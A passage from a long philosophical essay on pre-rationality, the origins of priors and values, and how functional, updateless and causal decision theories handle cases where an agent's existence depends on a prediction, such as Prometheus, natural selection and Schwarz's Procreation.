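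Suppose B lands heads, and the optimistic AI asks the programmer where its prior came from and is told. The AI regards the tosses as independent, so conditionalizing on the answer leaves its probability for heads on A at 0.6. If origins matter only as ordinary evidence, the AI doesn't need to do anything more.

Now let q be its pre-prior. The pre-rationality condition requires that

q(A lands heads | optimistic prior) = 0.6 and
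q(A lands heads | pessimistic prior) = 0.4.

But the AI's prior depends only on coin B. If A is independent of B, then learning which prior the AI received can't change the probability of heads on A, so both of these quantities must equal q(A lands heads), which can't be both 0.6 and 0.4. The pre-prior that the AI would most naturally adopt, with its own 0.6 for heads on A and even odds for B, meets the first requirement but fails the second.

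The amount of correlation that the condition demands is easy to calculate. Let b be the probability that B lands heads. Then q(A lands heads) = 0.6b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.4 + 0.2b, and the probability that both coins land heads is 0.6b. If the tosses were independent, that probability would be b × (0.4 + 0.2b). The difference is

0.6b − b(0.4 + 0.2b) = 0.2b(1 − b),

which is zero only if b is 0 or 1, so that the programmer was never really choosing. If B is a fair coin, two heads must have a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. The AI would have to believe that the programmer's toss carried information about a coin that nobody had tossed yet, although the programmer insists that it didn't.

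One could blame the programmer, who had no good reason to choose the prior that way. Dai considered this answer but did not think it would help people, whose priors depend partly on genes that evolution and chance selected. Any AI that people build with a prior will inherit some of that randomness.

### Riana, Sally and the sanity of one's maker

Yudkowsky replied to Dai with a case in which the agent seems right to violate the condition. The prize in a lottery with 1,000 tickets is a kit for building an AI. Rational Riana wins and builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1/1,000 chance of winning, regardless of who won before. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally would have won the kit. She thinks that tickets in her hand are especially lucky, so her AI would have given her next ticket a 1/10 chance. Riana's AI knows all this, and Yudkowsky thought it could reasonably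 regard the AI that Sally would have built as irrational, just as he would regard the beliefs he might have held if he had been born in the Dark Ages.

The condition doesn't allow this. It requires the pre-prior of Riana's AI to give Sally's next ticket a 1/1,000 chance of winning if Riana won the kit and a 1/10 chance if Sally did. To count as pre-rational without changing its prior, Riana's AI would have to adopt Sally's superstition that her next ticket is a hundred times as likely to win in the worlds where she has already won once.

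Hanson accepted that, by his definition, someone is not pre-rational if she reasonably thinks a crazy programmer would have given her crazy beliefs. He said his main target was people who all know that none of them is crazy but still defend their disagreements by saying that their priors differ. But if Riana's AI is rational and violates the condition, the condition is not a general requirement of rationality. It might still hold among sane priors, but an agent would need some other way to tell which priors are sane. Yudkowsky hinted that one could instead deny that Riana's AI could have been Sally's AI. But without a principle for deciding which alternatives count, the sisters could say the same about each other's genes.

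Dai suspected that the condition makes sense only for agents with a rational creator. Hanson denied this and said the point was for an agent to consider the information in how she was created. Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, finds each of them partly right. The equation does treat every possible prior as though it had been assigned for good reasons. But Hanson expects people to notice that part of what they inherited is random, correct for that part, and end up with a prior whose remaining sources they can endorse.

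### How to repair a prior

Dai's main complaint was that Hanson did not explain how to make this correction. Hanson suggested that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should replace her prior with the one her pre-prior implies she should have. Dai pointed out that this doesn't help the optimistic AI. Given that it received the optimistic prior, its pre-prior assigns heads on A a probability of 0.6, which its actual prior already matches. The AI fails the condition only because of what it would have believed if B had landed tails. The condition also doesn't determine which prior should replace the current one, since an AI that gave heads on A a probability of 0.9 however B landed would satisfy it too.

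Part of an answer comes from a generalization in Hanson's 2006 paper. People learn about genetics during their lives, so their pre-agents could not have known about it. Hanson therefore lets both sides of the equation take some background knowledge K as given:

qi(E | p1, …, pN, K) = pi(E | K).

In Dai's example, let K be the fact that an independent coin chose the AI's prior. Given K, the left side is the same for the optimistic and the pessimistic prior, so the right side must be the same too. The two priors may differ at first, but they must give heads on A the same probability once the AI learns how the programmer chose between them. A pre-rational prior would therefore include conditional probabilities that correct it when the AI learns K. The AI's actual prior doesn't include them, so its probability for heads stays at 0.6.

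Demski describes a robot that does contain such instructions. Cosmic rays occasionally strike its memory and alter its beliefs, in effect giving it a new prior. Its designers can't prevent this, but they can write its probabilities so that, unless the damage is too great, it restores its old beliefs when it finds evidence of a strike. The fact that a ray hit a particular memory cell is then the background knowledge that returns the robot to pre-rationality. The robot can do this only because its designers anticipated the problem. Demski shares Hanson's feeling that something is wrong with an AI that knows its optimism is random but keeps it, though he has no general account of what that AI's prior should have looked like.

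Demski also doubts that a condition on pre-priors can bind an ordinary agent. Nobody has a pre-prior or makes decisions with one. A theorist constructs it from an agent's beliefs to state the requirement, and he asks why the agent should care about it. He thinks people do find the argument relevant to their own beliefs, so there may be a better way to formulate it.

Hanson answered Demski that nobody could expect a complete recipe for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was only adding one more constraint to a slowly growing list. Demski thought this missed what was odd about Dai's AI, which violates no law of probability or of expected utility. But he agreed that it was too early to demand such a recipe. When John Nash proposed his concept of equilibrium in games, it would have been unfair to ask him how players would reach one. Game theorists later found that players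 generally have trouble reaching one, which counts in favour of less demanding concepts. Demski thinks it will likewise count against pre-rationality if nobody ever explains how an agent could become pre-rational.

One obvious repair is to move to the average of the priors that one might have had. A commenter on Demski's post saw no point in averaging guesses that nobody had reason to trust. Another replied that averaging helps because it removes variance and leaves the bias as it was. Suppose that everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the number rolled as their prior for that proposition. The possible priors run from 0.1 to 0.6, and their average is 0.35. If the penalty for an inaccurate probability is the square of its distance from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), then people who move to 0.35 reduce their average penalty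 by about 0.029, whether the propositions are true or false.

But someone who rolled a six thinks the proposition has a 0.6 chance of being true. By her own calculation, stating 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating the average, 0.35, has one of 0.3025. Averaging looks better only to someone who regards the roll as noise, as a pre-agent would. The argument for averaging therefore presupposes the outside standpoint it was meant to support.

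Dai tried to do without that standpoint. The optimistic AI can reason that the pessimistic AI, had it existed, would have faced the same situation with heads and tails reversed. If one of them moves to 0.5, the other would presumably do so by the same argument. Neither can infer this about any other number, because swapping heads and tails changes every probability except 0.5. So each settles on 0.5, although it has learned nothing about coin A.

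The same penalty shows why the AIs might agree to this. The optimistic AI expects any AI that states a probability x for heads to receive a penalty of 0.24 + (x − 0.6)². If both possible AIs keep their priors, it expects a penalty of 0.24 for the optimistic one and 0.28 for the pessimistic one, an average of 0.26. If both move to 0.5, it expects a penalty of 0.25 for each. The pessimistic AI expects the same penalties with the roles reversed. Each therefore considers the exchange an improvement, provided that it cares as much about the accuracy of the AI it might have been as about its own. An AI that cared only about its own accuracy would keep its prior.

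Dai wondered whether Riana's AI might trade with Sally's in this way too. That seems much less attractive, since no number between 1/1,000 and 1/10 is a natural compromise, and Riana's AI would be making concessions to a superstition. He also noted that agents who follow UDT coordinate across possible worlds when they choose their policies, without literally changing their priors, but he was unsure whether this would be enough.

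### Irrelevant influences on belief

Philosophers have debated similar cases without Hanson's framework. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

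Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, holds that Cohen's discovery should worry him only if it suggests that he has broken his own standards of reasoning. A pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii should lose confidence if she notices that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her judgement, even if her calculation was flawless. If Oxford made its students too ready to accept their teachers' arguments, Cohen is in the pilot's position. But if the two universities taught different fundamental standards, which their students applied perfectly, Elga thinks Cohen has no special reason to doubt his conclusion.

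Elga's most extreme example is very close to Dai's. Jill believes in God, and her twin brother Jack does not. Their parents reveal that when the twins were infants, they tossed a coin to decide which twin would get a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. The coin has no bearing on whether God exists. Under Hanson's condition, Jill can't both accept this story and keep a prior that depends on the coin. Elga says that she may, after full reflection, stand by her belief and conclude that she was lucky. If that were never reasonable, he argues, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had determined how she makes judgements, even though Jill's parents could show her a video of the toss.

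Hanson could reply that Jill should accept the evidence and then adopt an opinion she would have held however the coin had landed. Elga rules this out by supposing that the treatments also affect how the twins respond to learning about the treatments. Every opinion open to Jill then depends on the coin. The example shows that she can't reasonably be blamed for failing to become pre-rational, but an ideal can still be correct even if some people can't reach it.

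White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts by distinguishing a cause of a belief from a reason for it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports his conclusion that learning about an irrelevant influence threatens a belief only through something else, such as disagreement with other intelligent people. Hanson instead argues from the origins of priors to a conclusion about disagreement. His condition applies even to Dai's AI, which can disagree only with an AI that never existed. Vavova rejects White's conclusion because, if a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same belief, nobody would dissent, but people who found out would still have reason to worry.

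Vavova's test case is an experiment in which subjects watch a video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. Afterwards they learn that the video used subliminal cues to prime half of them to misread the data. A subject who found the data convincing can't dismiss this on the grounds that pet therapy obviously works, so she must have been in the other group. She has to set aside her opinion about pet therapy, along with the data behind it, and ask how likely it is that she misjudged the data. Under Vavova's principle, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. She rejects the stronger demand that they revise whenever they lack independent reason to think they are right, because no one could have such reason for all her beliefs at once.

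This principle distinguishes two cases that Hanson's condition treats alike. Dai's optimistic AI can set aside its opinion of coin A and see that a coin flip determined which of two conflicting priors it got, and that neither prior had better credentials. It therefore has reason to revise its prior, though the principle doesn't settle what its new probability should be. Riana's AI has no reason to revise, because it can tell from Sally's general habits of thought that Sally's AI would have been the unreliable one.

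The principle gives no guidance, however, about a belief on which all the agent's other beliefs rest. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief depends on the disputed distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have no beliefs left with which to judge his own reliability, so she concludes that he need not revise his belief in it. An agent's whole prior is in much the same position. It can be judged from the standpoint of Hanson's pre-agent, but the pre-agent is imaginary, so Demski's question of why an actual agent should defer to it still applies.

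### Inherited values

Genes and upbringing also shape what people want, so Dai asked why the pre-rationality condition should apply to priors and not to utility functions. If a rational agent reasons like a pre-agent who has learned which prior she received, perhaps she should also act like a pre-agent who has learned which utility function she received. But learning a fact does not change the pre-agent's utility function, so every version of the agent that nature might have produced would have to share that function. People would then have to give up most of what is distinctive about their values. Dai offered this as a reductio of pre-rationality unless someone could explain why the condition should apply only to beliefs.

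Hanson agreed that people should consider how they came by their preferences, but he denied that they must therefore have the same ones. He said an agent's values can reasonably vary with her because they are about her, but her beliefs are about the world, so she should not want them to vary if only she were different. Suppose a gene makes one sister love the sea and the other love mountains. Neither has to think her gene gave her the better preference. If the gene instead makes them assign different probabilities to a good harvest, one sister's probability is less accurate than the other's.

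Dai suspected that the line between objective and subjective does not match the line between the prior and the utility function, though he called this little more than a vague idea. Hanson answered that many different pairs of the two would produce the same choices, and that he chooses among them by putting what concerns the world into the prior and what concerns the agent into the utility function. Demski has a doubt similar to Dai's. He finds it reasonable for two people to average their beliefs when they discover that they differ only because of genetic chance, but unreasonable for them to average their values, although he considers the distinction somewhat fuzzy. Hanson's reply works well for a love of the sea but less well for moral convictions, which many people take to be about something beyond themselves.

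The philosopher Sharon Street makes a separate argument about those convictions in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She addresses realists, who hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes may be. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and Street asks how realists can explain the relation between that influence and these independent truths about value. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolved values to be even roughly correct. If there is one, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped the truths about value, which Street considers poor science. People would have come to value caring for their children whether or not it was independently good, because those who cared for their children left more descendants. She concludes that value depends on people's attitudes.

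Realists have resisted both parts of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that, for a particular normative claim, realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false, so evolution adds nothing to the worries they already had. A Harvard seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), discusses another common reply, that the argument would equally undermine independent reasons for belief. Many people find that conclusion much harder to accept. Dai had extended an argument about beliefs to values in the hope that the result would look absurd, and realists who give this reply extend an argument about values to beliefs for the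 same purpose.

Street's argument and Hanson's differ most in the kind of origin they consider. Hanson objects to differences between individuals that come from a random draw, but not to what the whole species shares, which is Street's main concern. Street's argument also doesn't require anyone to change her values. Someone who gives up realism can accept that she cares about her children because of natural selection, and go on caring about them as before. Hanson's condition does require the sister who expects a good harvest only because of a gene to change her expectation, unless she can show that the gene had something to do with the harvest.

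## The view that an agent should choose as if its origins were still open

Hanson's pre-agent judges priors from a standpoint at which nobody has yet received one. Supporters of FDT and UDT want an agent to choose from a similar standpoint. They think the person in front of Prometheus's boxes should carry out the policy that would look best if it were still open whether Prometheus will create her. They don't ask her to doubt that she exists.

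One argument for this view concerns the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to leave her worse off. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing two transparent boxes, because she knows that she will take both if she sees the million and that the predictor can foresee this. An agent who follows FDT would leave the $1,000 behind even if she saw the million, so she has no use for a blindfold.

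An agent who sees the problem coming could also commit herself to taking one box. The person Prometheus made can do neither, because she can't avoid learning that she exists, and she was only a blueprint when he made his guess. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a Newcomb predictor who also makes her prediction before the agent is born. A follower of CDT who can bind herself at any moment of her life still takes both boxes, because even her first moment is too late to affect the prediction. Any remedy for such an agent has to lie in her decision rule.

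### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham proposed a rule of this kind in reply to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, at increasing speed, all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece changes whether the total she accepts is finite or infinite, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues blamed this result on her inability to commit, not on the theory she follows. Meacham objects that an Eve who could commit would be in a different situation with more options, and that her success in that situation wouldn't justify a theory's bad advice in the original one.

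His own rule, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what she would have committed herself to, whether or not she ever had the chance. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w. The term ic(w : S) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she acts on S. In the evidential version of the theory she conditionalizes on S, and in the causal version she considers only what acting on S would bring about. What she has learned doesn't affect which strategy is best, but it still influences what she does, because a decision problem, as Meacham defines it, includes her current beliefs. A strategy can therefore assign different acts to agents who have learned different things.

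Applying this to Prometheus requires deciding what the initial probabilities are. They could be the ones the agent had when she first believed anything, but by then she already existed and may have been certain of it. In a Newcomb case Meacham considers, the agent's first probabilities already include the contents of the boxes, and even a follower of EDT who can commit herself takes both. He finds it more attractive to use ur-priors, the probabilities an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Such an agent would lack evidence of her own existence, so only ur-priors leave open whether Prometheus created her.

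Even then, a follower of the causal version takes both boxes. Prometheus guessed before she was born, so nothing she does affects the guess, and her creation has the same probability p under either strategy. If V is the value of her life apart from the money, she compares p(V + $100) for taking only Box B with p(V + $200) for taking both. A follower of the evidential version takes only Box B, because people with that strategy are much more likely to exist.

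FDT therefore requires more than refusing to update. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes it as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) likewise treat choosing policies as only the first of two ideas behind UDT. An agent who follows FDT imagines her decision procedure giving a different output and Prometheus's guess changing with it. This makes sense only if his guess depended on that procedure, and Omega never says how Prometheus made his guesses. If he worked through how each person would reason, she takes only Box B. If he just looked for a gene that tends to accompany one-boxing, she should treat the gene like the smoking lesion and take both boxes.

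Soares and Fallenstein also argue that agents who choose policies outperform agents who condition on what they observe, wherever the two act differently. Some policy always matches what a conditioning agent would do, but conditioning doesn't always lead an agent to act as the best policy would. This is true when one measures performance from the prior, but the dispute is about whether to measure it from there.

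Meacham considers a similar complaint, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current probabilities and not her initial ones. He replies that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes. In his view, a version of cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively right, and he admits that some aren't. For example, the theory implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there even though she expects to drink once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham concludes that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible.

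### The price of having existed

Suppose that Prometheus did model the agent's reasoning, with 99% accuracy. Let never existing have a utility of 0, and measure V in dollars. From the prior, the two policies are worth

only Box B: 0.99(V + 100) = 0.99V + 99
both boxes: 0.01(V + 200) = 0.01V + 2.

Taking only Box B is better whenever V is greater than about −$99, so the agent doesn't have to value her existence highly. Even if V is 0, taking only Box B is worth $99 and taking both boxes is worth $2, because an agent who would take both probably won't exist to collect the money. Prometheus doesn't have to be very accurate either. If V is $10,000, any accuracy above 50.25% is enough.

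The calculation assumes that never existing can be better or worse for the agent than living. *You're in Newcomb's Box* acknowledges that some readers will deny this. Aris Katsaris, a commenter there, argued that nobody can reward or punish a person who doesn't exist, so an offer addressed to such a person is only bait for suckers.

Katsaris was also the commenter who had Prometheus select people for choosing self-mutilation over a million dollars. Let C be the cost of the mutilation. With 99% accuracy, the policy of accepting it is worth 0.99(V − C), and the policy of taking the money is worth 0.01(V + 1,000,000). Accepting is better if

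V > (0.99C + 10,000) / 0.98,

which is roughly 1.01C + $10,200. If the agent would need $5 million to make up for the injury, V has to be at least $5.06 million. The million on offer hardly matters, because people who would take it so rarely get the chance. At the 99.99% accuracy that Katsaris had in mind, V needs to exceed $5 million by only about $600.

The condition therefore requires little more than that an injured life be better than none, and most people would probably say that theirs would be. On this view, they ought to mutilate themselves, although when they choose, doing so costs them $6 million in total and gains them nothing. The policy looks attractive in the original problem partly because it costs only $100 there.

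The bloggers omnizoid and Heighn have argued at length over a similar case. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid imagines a being who creates only people it expects to cut off their own legs. Heighn, who defends functional decision theory, agrees that these people should cut off their legs. Heighn argues that an agent's decision procedure also runs in the being's head, and that if it decides there to keep the legs, the agent is never created. omnizoid answers that people make decisions only after they exist, when the probability that they exist is already 1.

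In 2026 the same blogger, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which contains a version in which nobody's existence is at stake. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those it predicts will cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. By the reasoning above, a person who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg. This seems wrong, and doubts about the value of never existing can't explain why, because she existed all along.

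Heighn's remark about the predictor's head suggests a different defence, in which the agent's origins may really be open. Radford Neal, a statistician who defends CDT, develops the idea for the ordinary Newcomb problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He argues that someone could build a moderately accurate predictor today from statistical patterns, and that anyone facing it should take both boxes. He thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, someone facing the predictor can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. Even CDT then favours taking one box, because choosing one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the opaque box.

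The same reasoning applies if Prometheus runs simulations. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the person, and expects both to choose alike. If she is the simulation, taking only Box B causes Prometheus to create someone with a life worth V + $100, while taking both boxes causes him to create nobody. If she is the person, taking only Box B gives her a life worth V + $100, and taking both gives her one worth V + $200. The expected value is therefore V + $100 for taking only Box B and V/2 + $100 for taking both, so she should take only Box B whenever V is positive, provided that as a simulation she would care about the person.

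Bentham's Bulldog finds this strange, because one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and the agent knows that she is conscious. But if that knowledge changes her choice, she no longer reasons as the simulation does, unless the simulation wrongly believes that it is conscious too. A more serious limitation is that the defence covers only predictors who simulate the agent. It gives no reason to leave Box A behind if Prometheus made his prediction in some other way, and it can't apply to natural selection, which involves no simulation.

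### Natural selection in place of Prometheus

HonoredB calls natural selection Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The argument starts from ordinary explanations by purpose. A knife has a handle so that people can hold it without cutting themselves. Strictly, it has a handle because a designer expected people to hold it that way, but everyone accepts the shorter answer, which explains an earlier fact by a later use. HonoredB claims that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem has to take such answers literally. If Box B is full because she will leave Box A behind, then by the same logic she exists because she will have many children. Never having existed would be bad for her, so she has a reason to have them, even by cheating or worse.

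HonoredB anticipated several objections. One is that people no longer live as their distant ancestors did. HonoredB answered that they do live in the environment of some of their ancestors, and that someone whose parents had not been disposed to have children would almost certainly not exist. Another is that natural selection has no mind to bargain with. HonoredB answered that one-boxers would still take one box if a physical law filled it.

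The conclusion is milder than the argument makes it sound. Let e₁ be the agent's chance of existing if her policy is to put reproduction first, and e₀ her chance if she simply does what she thinks best. If putting reproduction first would cost her k, the policy is worth it when e₁(V − k) > e₀V, or

k / V < 1 − e₀/e₁.

For Prometheus, the right side is about 0.99, so she should give up almost everything that makes her life worth having. If her policy on children made only a 1% difference to her chance of existing, she should give up no more than 1% of V. HonoredB accordingly advised making sacrifices to Azathoth without worshipping it. But someone who puts a very high value on having existed might still have to give up a great deal.

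Yudkowsky replied that the agent owes nothing. Natural selection produces descendants of those who reproduced, without predicting whether the descendants will reproduce too. It contains no model of her and no computation resembling hers, so her decision gives her no evidence about what it did. In the formula, e₀ therefore equals e₁. Another commenter reached the same result by classing the problem with the smoking lesion. On that view, any theory that recommends both smoking and taking one box in Newcomb's problem avoids HonoredB's conclusion.

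That answer works for FDT, but not for every theory that evaluates policies from the prior. A follower of the evidential version of Meacham's theory sets aside her knowledge that she exists, then considers how her existence correlates with her strategy. If people who choose to have few children tend to carry genes that made their ancestors less fertile, e₀ is lower than e₁, and the theory gives her some reason to have more children.

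HonoredB was not fully convinced by Yudkowsky's reply. Suppose Omega says that the boxes were filled by an evolutionary process trained on copies of every human mind that has existed, in chronological order. The process doesn't know that it is predicting anything, but it behaves like a predictor. HonoredB thought this switch should not change anyone's answer to Newcomb's problem, as long as the prize is large enough to make up for the process's errors.

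This may well be right about the trained process, but it leaves out what made Prometheus special. Training produces a predictor that examines the player and fills the boxes accordingly, whereas natural selection produces the player herself, and nothing examines her before she is conceived. The closest thing to a prediction of her choice is what her ancestors chose, and they would have had to choose for the same reasons she does. One commenter thought this might hold for very simple considerations, but that anyone weighing an argument as elaborate as HonoredB's is considering something her ancestors never did. Another described a planet where conditions stay almost unchanged for an enormous number of generations and no message can pass from one to the next. People there would have reason to take HonoredB's argument seriously, because their ancestors would have met it in the same circumstances.

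Parents are a more realistic stand-in for Prometheus. HonoredB remarked that some couples must have had a child only because they were justifiably confident about how the child would turn out, and that some of their expectations must have been repugnant. Suppose a couple had a son only because they expected him to give up his own plans for the family farm, and that such predictions are right 60% of the time. Then e₀/e₁ is 0.4/0.6, and he should be willing to give up as much as a third of V for the farm. An FDT agent can escape this only if her parents based their prediction on something other than her reasoning, such as how farmers' children usually behave. HonoredB noted that the argument would also give an AI a reason to fulfil its creators' intentions.

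FDT therefore has to distinguish predictions that depend on an agent's decision procedure from those that merely correlate with it. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the line is sharp. He imagines an observer who looks for a physical trait that makes people likely to take one box, and fills the box accordingly. If the observer gradually becomes more sophisticated, an agent who follows FDT must at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Heighn replies in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* that the observer's sophistication is irrelevant, because only whether two systems compute the same function matters. omnizoid sees no reason why it should matter whether a predictor runs the agent's procedure or infers its result from something else, if the odds and payoffs are the same.

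In the 2026 post, Bentham's Bulldog further argues that a real predictor would seldom run exactly the agent's procedure, and that FDT doesn't specify how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. If its defenders use correlation to decide, they end up with an updateless form of EDT, which brings back the smoking lesion problem. *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory 1*, a reply by a decision theorist, grants that FDT may be underdefined but holds that one can build well-defined variants that do what it was meant to do. Without such a definition, Yudkowsky's answer to HonoredB is persuasive for natural selection, which is clearly too unlike the agent's procedure, but of little help to the farmer's son.

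### Procreation

Schwarz gave the best-known case in which an agent's existence depends on a decision like the one the agent now faces. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would much rather have a miserable life than none. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Let his life be worth 5 without children and 2 with them, and let never existing be worth 0. Suppose that there is a 0.9 probability that his father did what FDT recommends. If the son follows FDT too, he imagines the recommendation changing for both of them, and calculates

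have children: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
stay childless: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5.

So he has children and is miserable. With these utilities, he would make the same choice whenever the probability of a match exceeded 5/7 (about 71%). A son who follows CDT takes his existence as given and stays childless, because that has a utility of 5 and having children has a utility of 2. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have a much worse life here than followers of CDT.

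Heighn objects that the case is unfair because the two sons face different problems. The father follows FDT, so if FDT recommended something different, a son who follows it might not exist, whereas a son who follows CDT can stay childless without putting his own existence at risk. When omnizoid replied that the miserable son could have followed CDT, Heighn answered that the son never had that option, because he was choosing only whether to have children.

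Heighn therefore proposes a version called Procreation*, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the son, whatever it is. The table gives each son's expected utility, calculated from the prior with the same numbers as before. The last row leaves out the sons who are never born.

| | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father follows FDT (Schwarz's case) | 1.8 | 4.5 |
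| Father follows CDT | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Father follows the son's theory (Procreation*) | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Procreation*, counting only sons who exist | 2 | 5 |

In Procreation*, FDT does better from the prior, since followers of CDT are rarely born. If the father follows CDT, as in the second row, he decides to remain childless whichever theory his son would have followed, so both kinds of son have the same small chance of existing, and both are happy if they do. Heighn is therefore mistaken in claiming that FDT also does better in this case because the son who follows FDT lives happily while the son who follows CDT almost certainly never exists.

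A commenter on Procreation* objected that the son already exists, so to prefer FDT he would have to care about how many of the possible worlds contain him, and that seems to be a matter of his preferences. Heighn replied that the decision procedure runs once or twice depending on its output, first in the father and then, if the father has a child, in the son. That describes the case fairly, but it doesn't explain why the son, who makes the second decision, should care about the first.

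Other critics argued that Schwarz's case is impossible. If every generation had children only because its own existence depended on the same decision, somebody must have come first, and that person had no such reason. Schwarz answered in 2019 that he never meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, so a follower of CDT could do better. In 2022 another commenter argued that the father must have faced a different choice, because his existence did not depend on it as his son's does. Schwarz pointed out that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. He added that CDT and EDT handle that belief without paradox, and that he would want to see FDT properly applied to the case before changing his mind. His answer seems sufficient, because the father could have held the same belief about his own father, and the belief could have been false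 at some point in the family's history.

In Meacham's global cohesive decision theory, an agent evaluates plans that assign a strategy to every possible agent, then does her own part in the best one. Meacham doesn't discuss procreation, but the son's best plan would be for his father to have children and for him to have none, which gives him a utility of 5, so he would stay childless. But if his father followed the same theory, the father would have stayed childless too, by the same reasoning about the grandfather. Evaluating everyone's strategies together therefore doesn't secure the son's existence unless something also ties his choice to his father's.

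### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A simple test is whether two agents who would act alike in the problem can expect the same payoff.

The Prometheus problem passes this test, but Schwarz's case fails it. A childless policy is worth 4.5 to a son who follows CDT but only 0.5 to a son who follows FDT, because his father would then have followed the same advice. In Procreation*, the policy is worth 0.5 to everyone. A problem can therefore be fair even when the agent's existence is at stake. It is unfair if her existence depended on how she reasons rather than on what she would do, as it would if Prometheus had created only followers of FDT. Natural selection is no more unfair than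 Prometheus, since it favoured ancestors for what they did, whatever their reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in the definition. A game could punish anyone who acts as a certain follower of FDT would act. The payoffs would depend only on the player's act, yet other followers of FDT would always lose. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare them with followers of CDT in a matching game that punishes acting like a follower of CDT. Heighn made the same kind of adjustment by replacing the father who follows FDT with one who follows the son's theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to find the matching game in general, and without a method it is easy to call a problem unfair whenever one's own theory does badly in it.

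Schwarz thinks that which problems count as fair varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. Causal theorists will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz thinks FDT does better across fair problems only if "depends" is defined to suit FDT.

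Schwarz later described a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million in the opaque box if and only if she has found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Two-boxers now get rich, and Schwarz sees no reason to call this unfair or more far-fetched than the original. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it unfair because it rewards behaviour in a different problem. But an agent who doesn't know which demon she is more likely to meet can't tell which disposition would serve her better. Schwarz would prefer to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test. He concedes that he can't prove it is the right test.

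*A Causal Modeling Perspective on Decision Theory* (2026) objects more generally that writers often rank one theory above another without saying how they measure success. In the case of Prometheus's 1,000 blueprints, the ranking depends on the measure. The 495 people who take only Box B get $100 each, which averages $99 across the 500 blueprints of their kind. The five who take both boxes get $200 each, which averages $2 across their 500 blueprints. Taking only Box B therefore does far better per blueprint, but taking both boxes pays twice as much per person. Choosing between these measures requires deciding whether people who never came to exist belong in the comparison, which was the original point of disagreement.

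## The view that selection supplies the decision rule itself

Yudkowsky answered HonoredB that natural selection never predicted anyone's choices, so nobody owes it anything. Selection could still matter to decision theory, because an agent who never thinks about her origins may choose by a rule that selection produced. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (Barta 2010), a LessWrong post from the year before HonoredB's, argues that people have inherited such a rule and experience it as morality.

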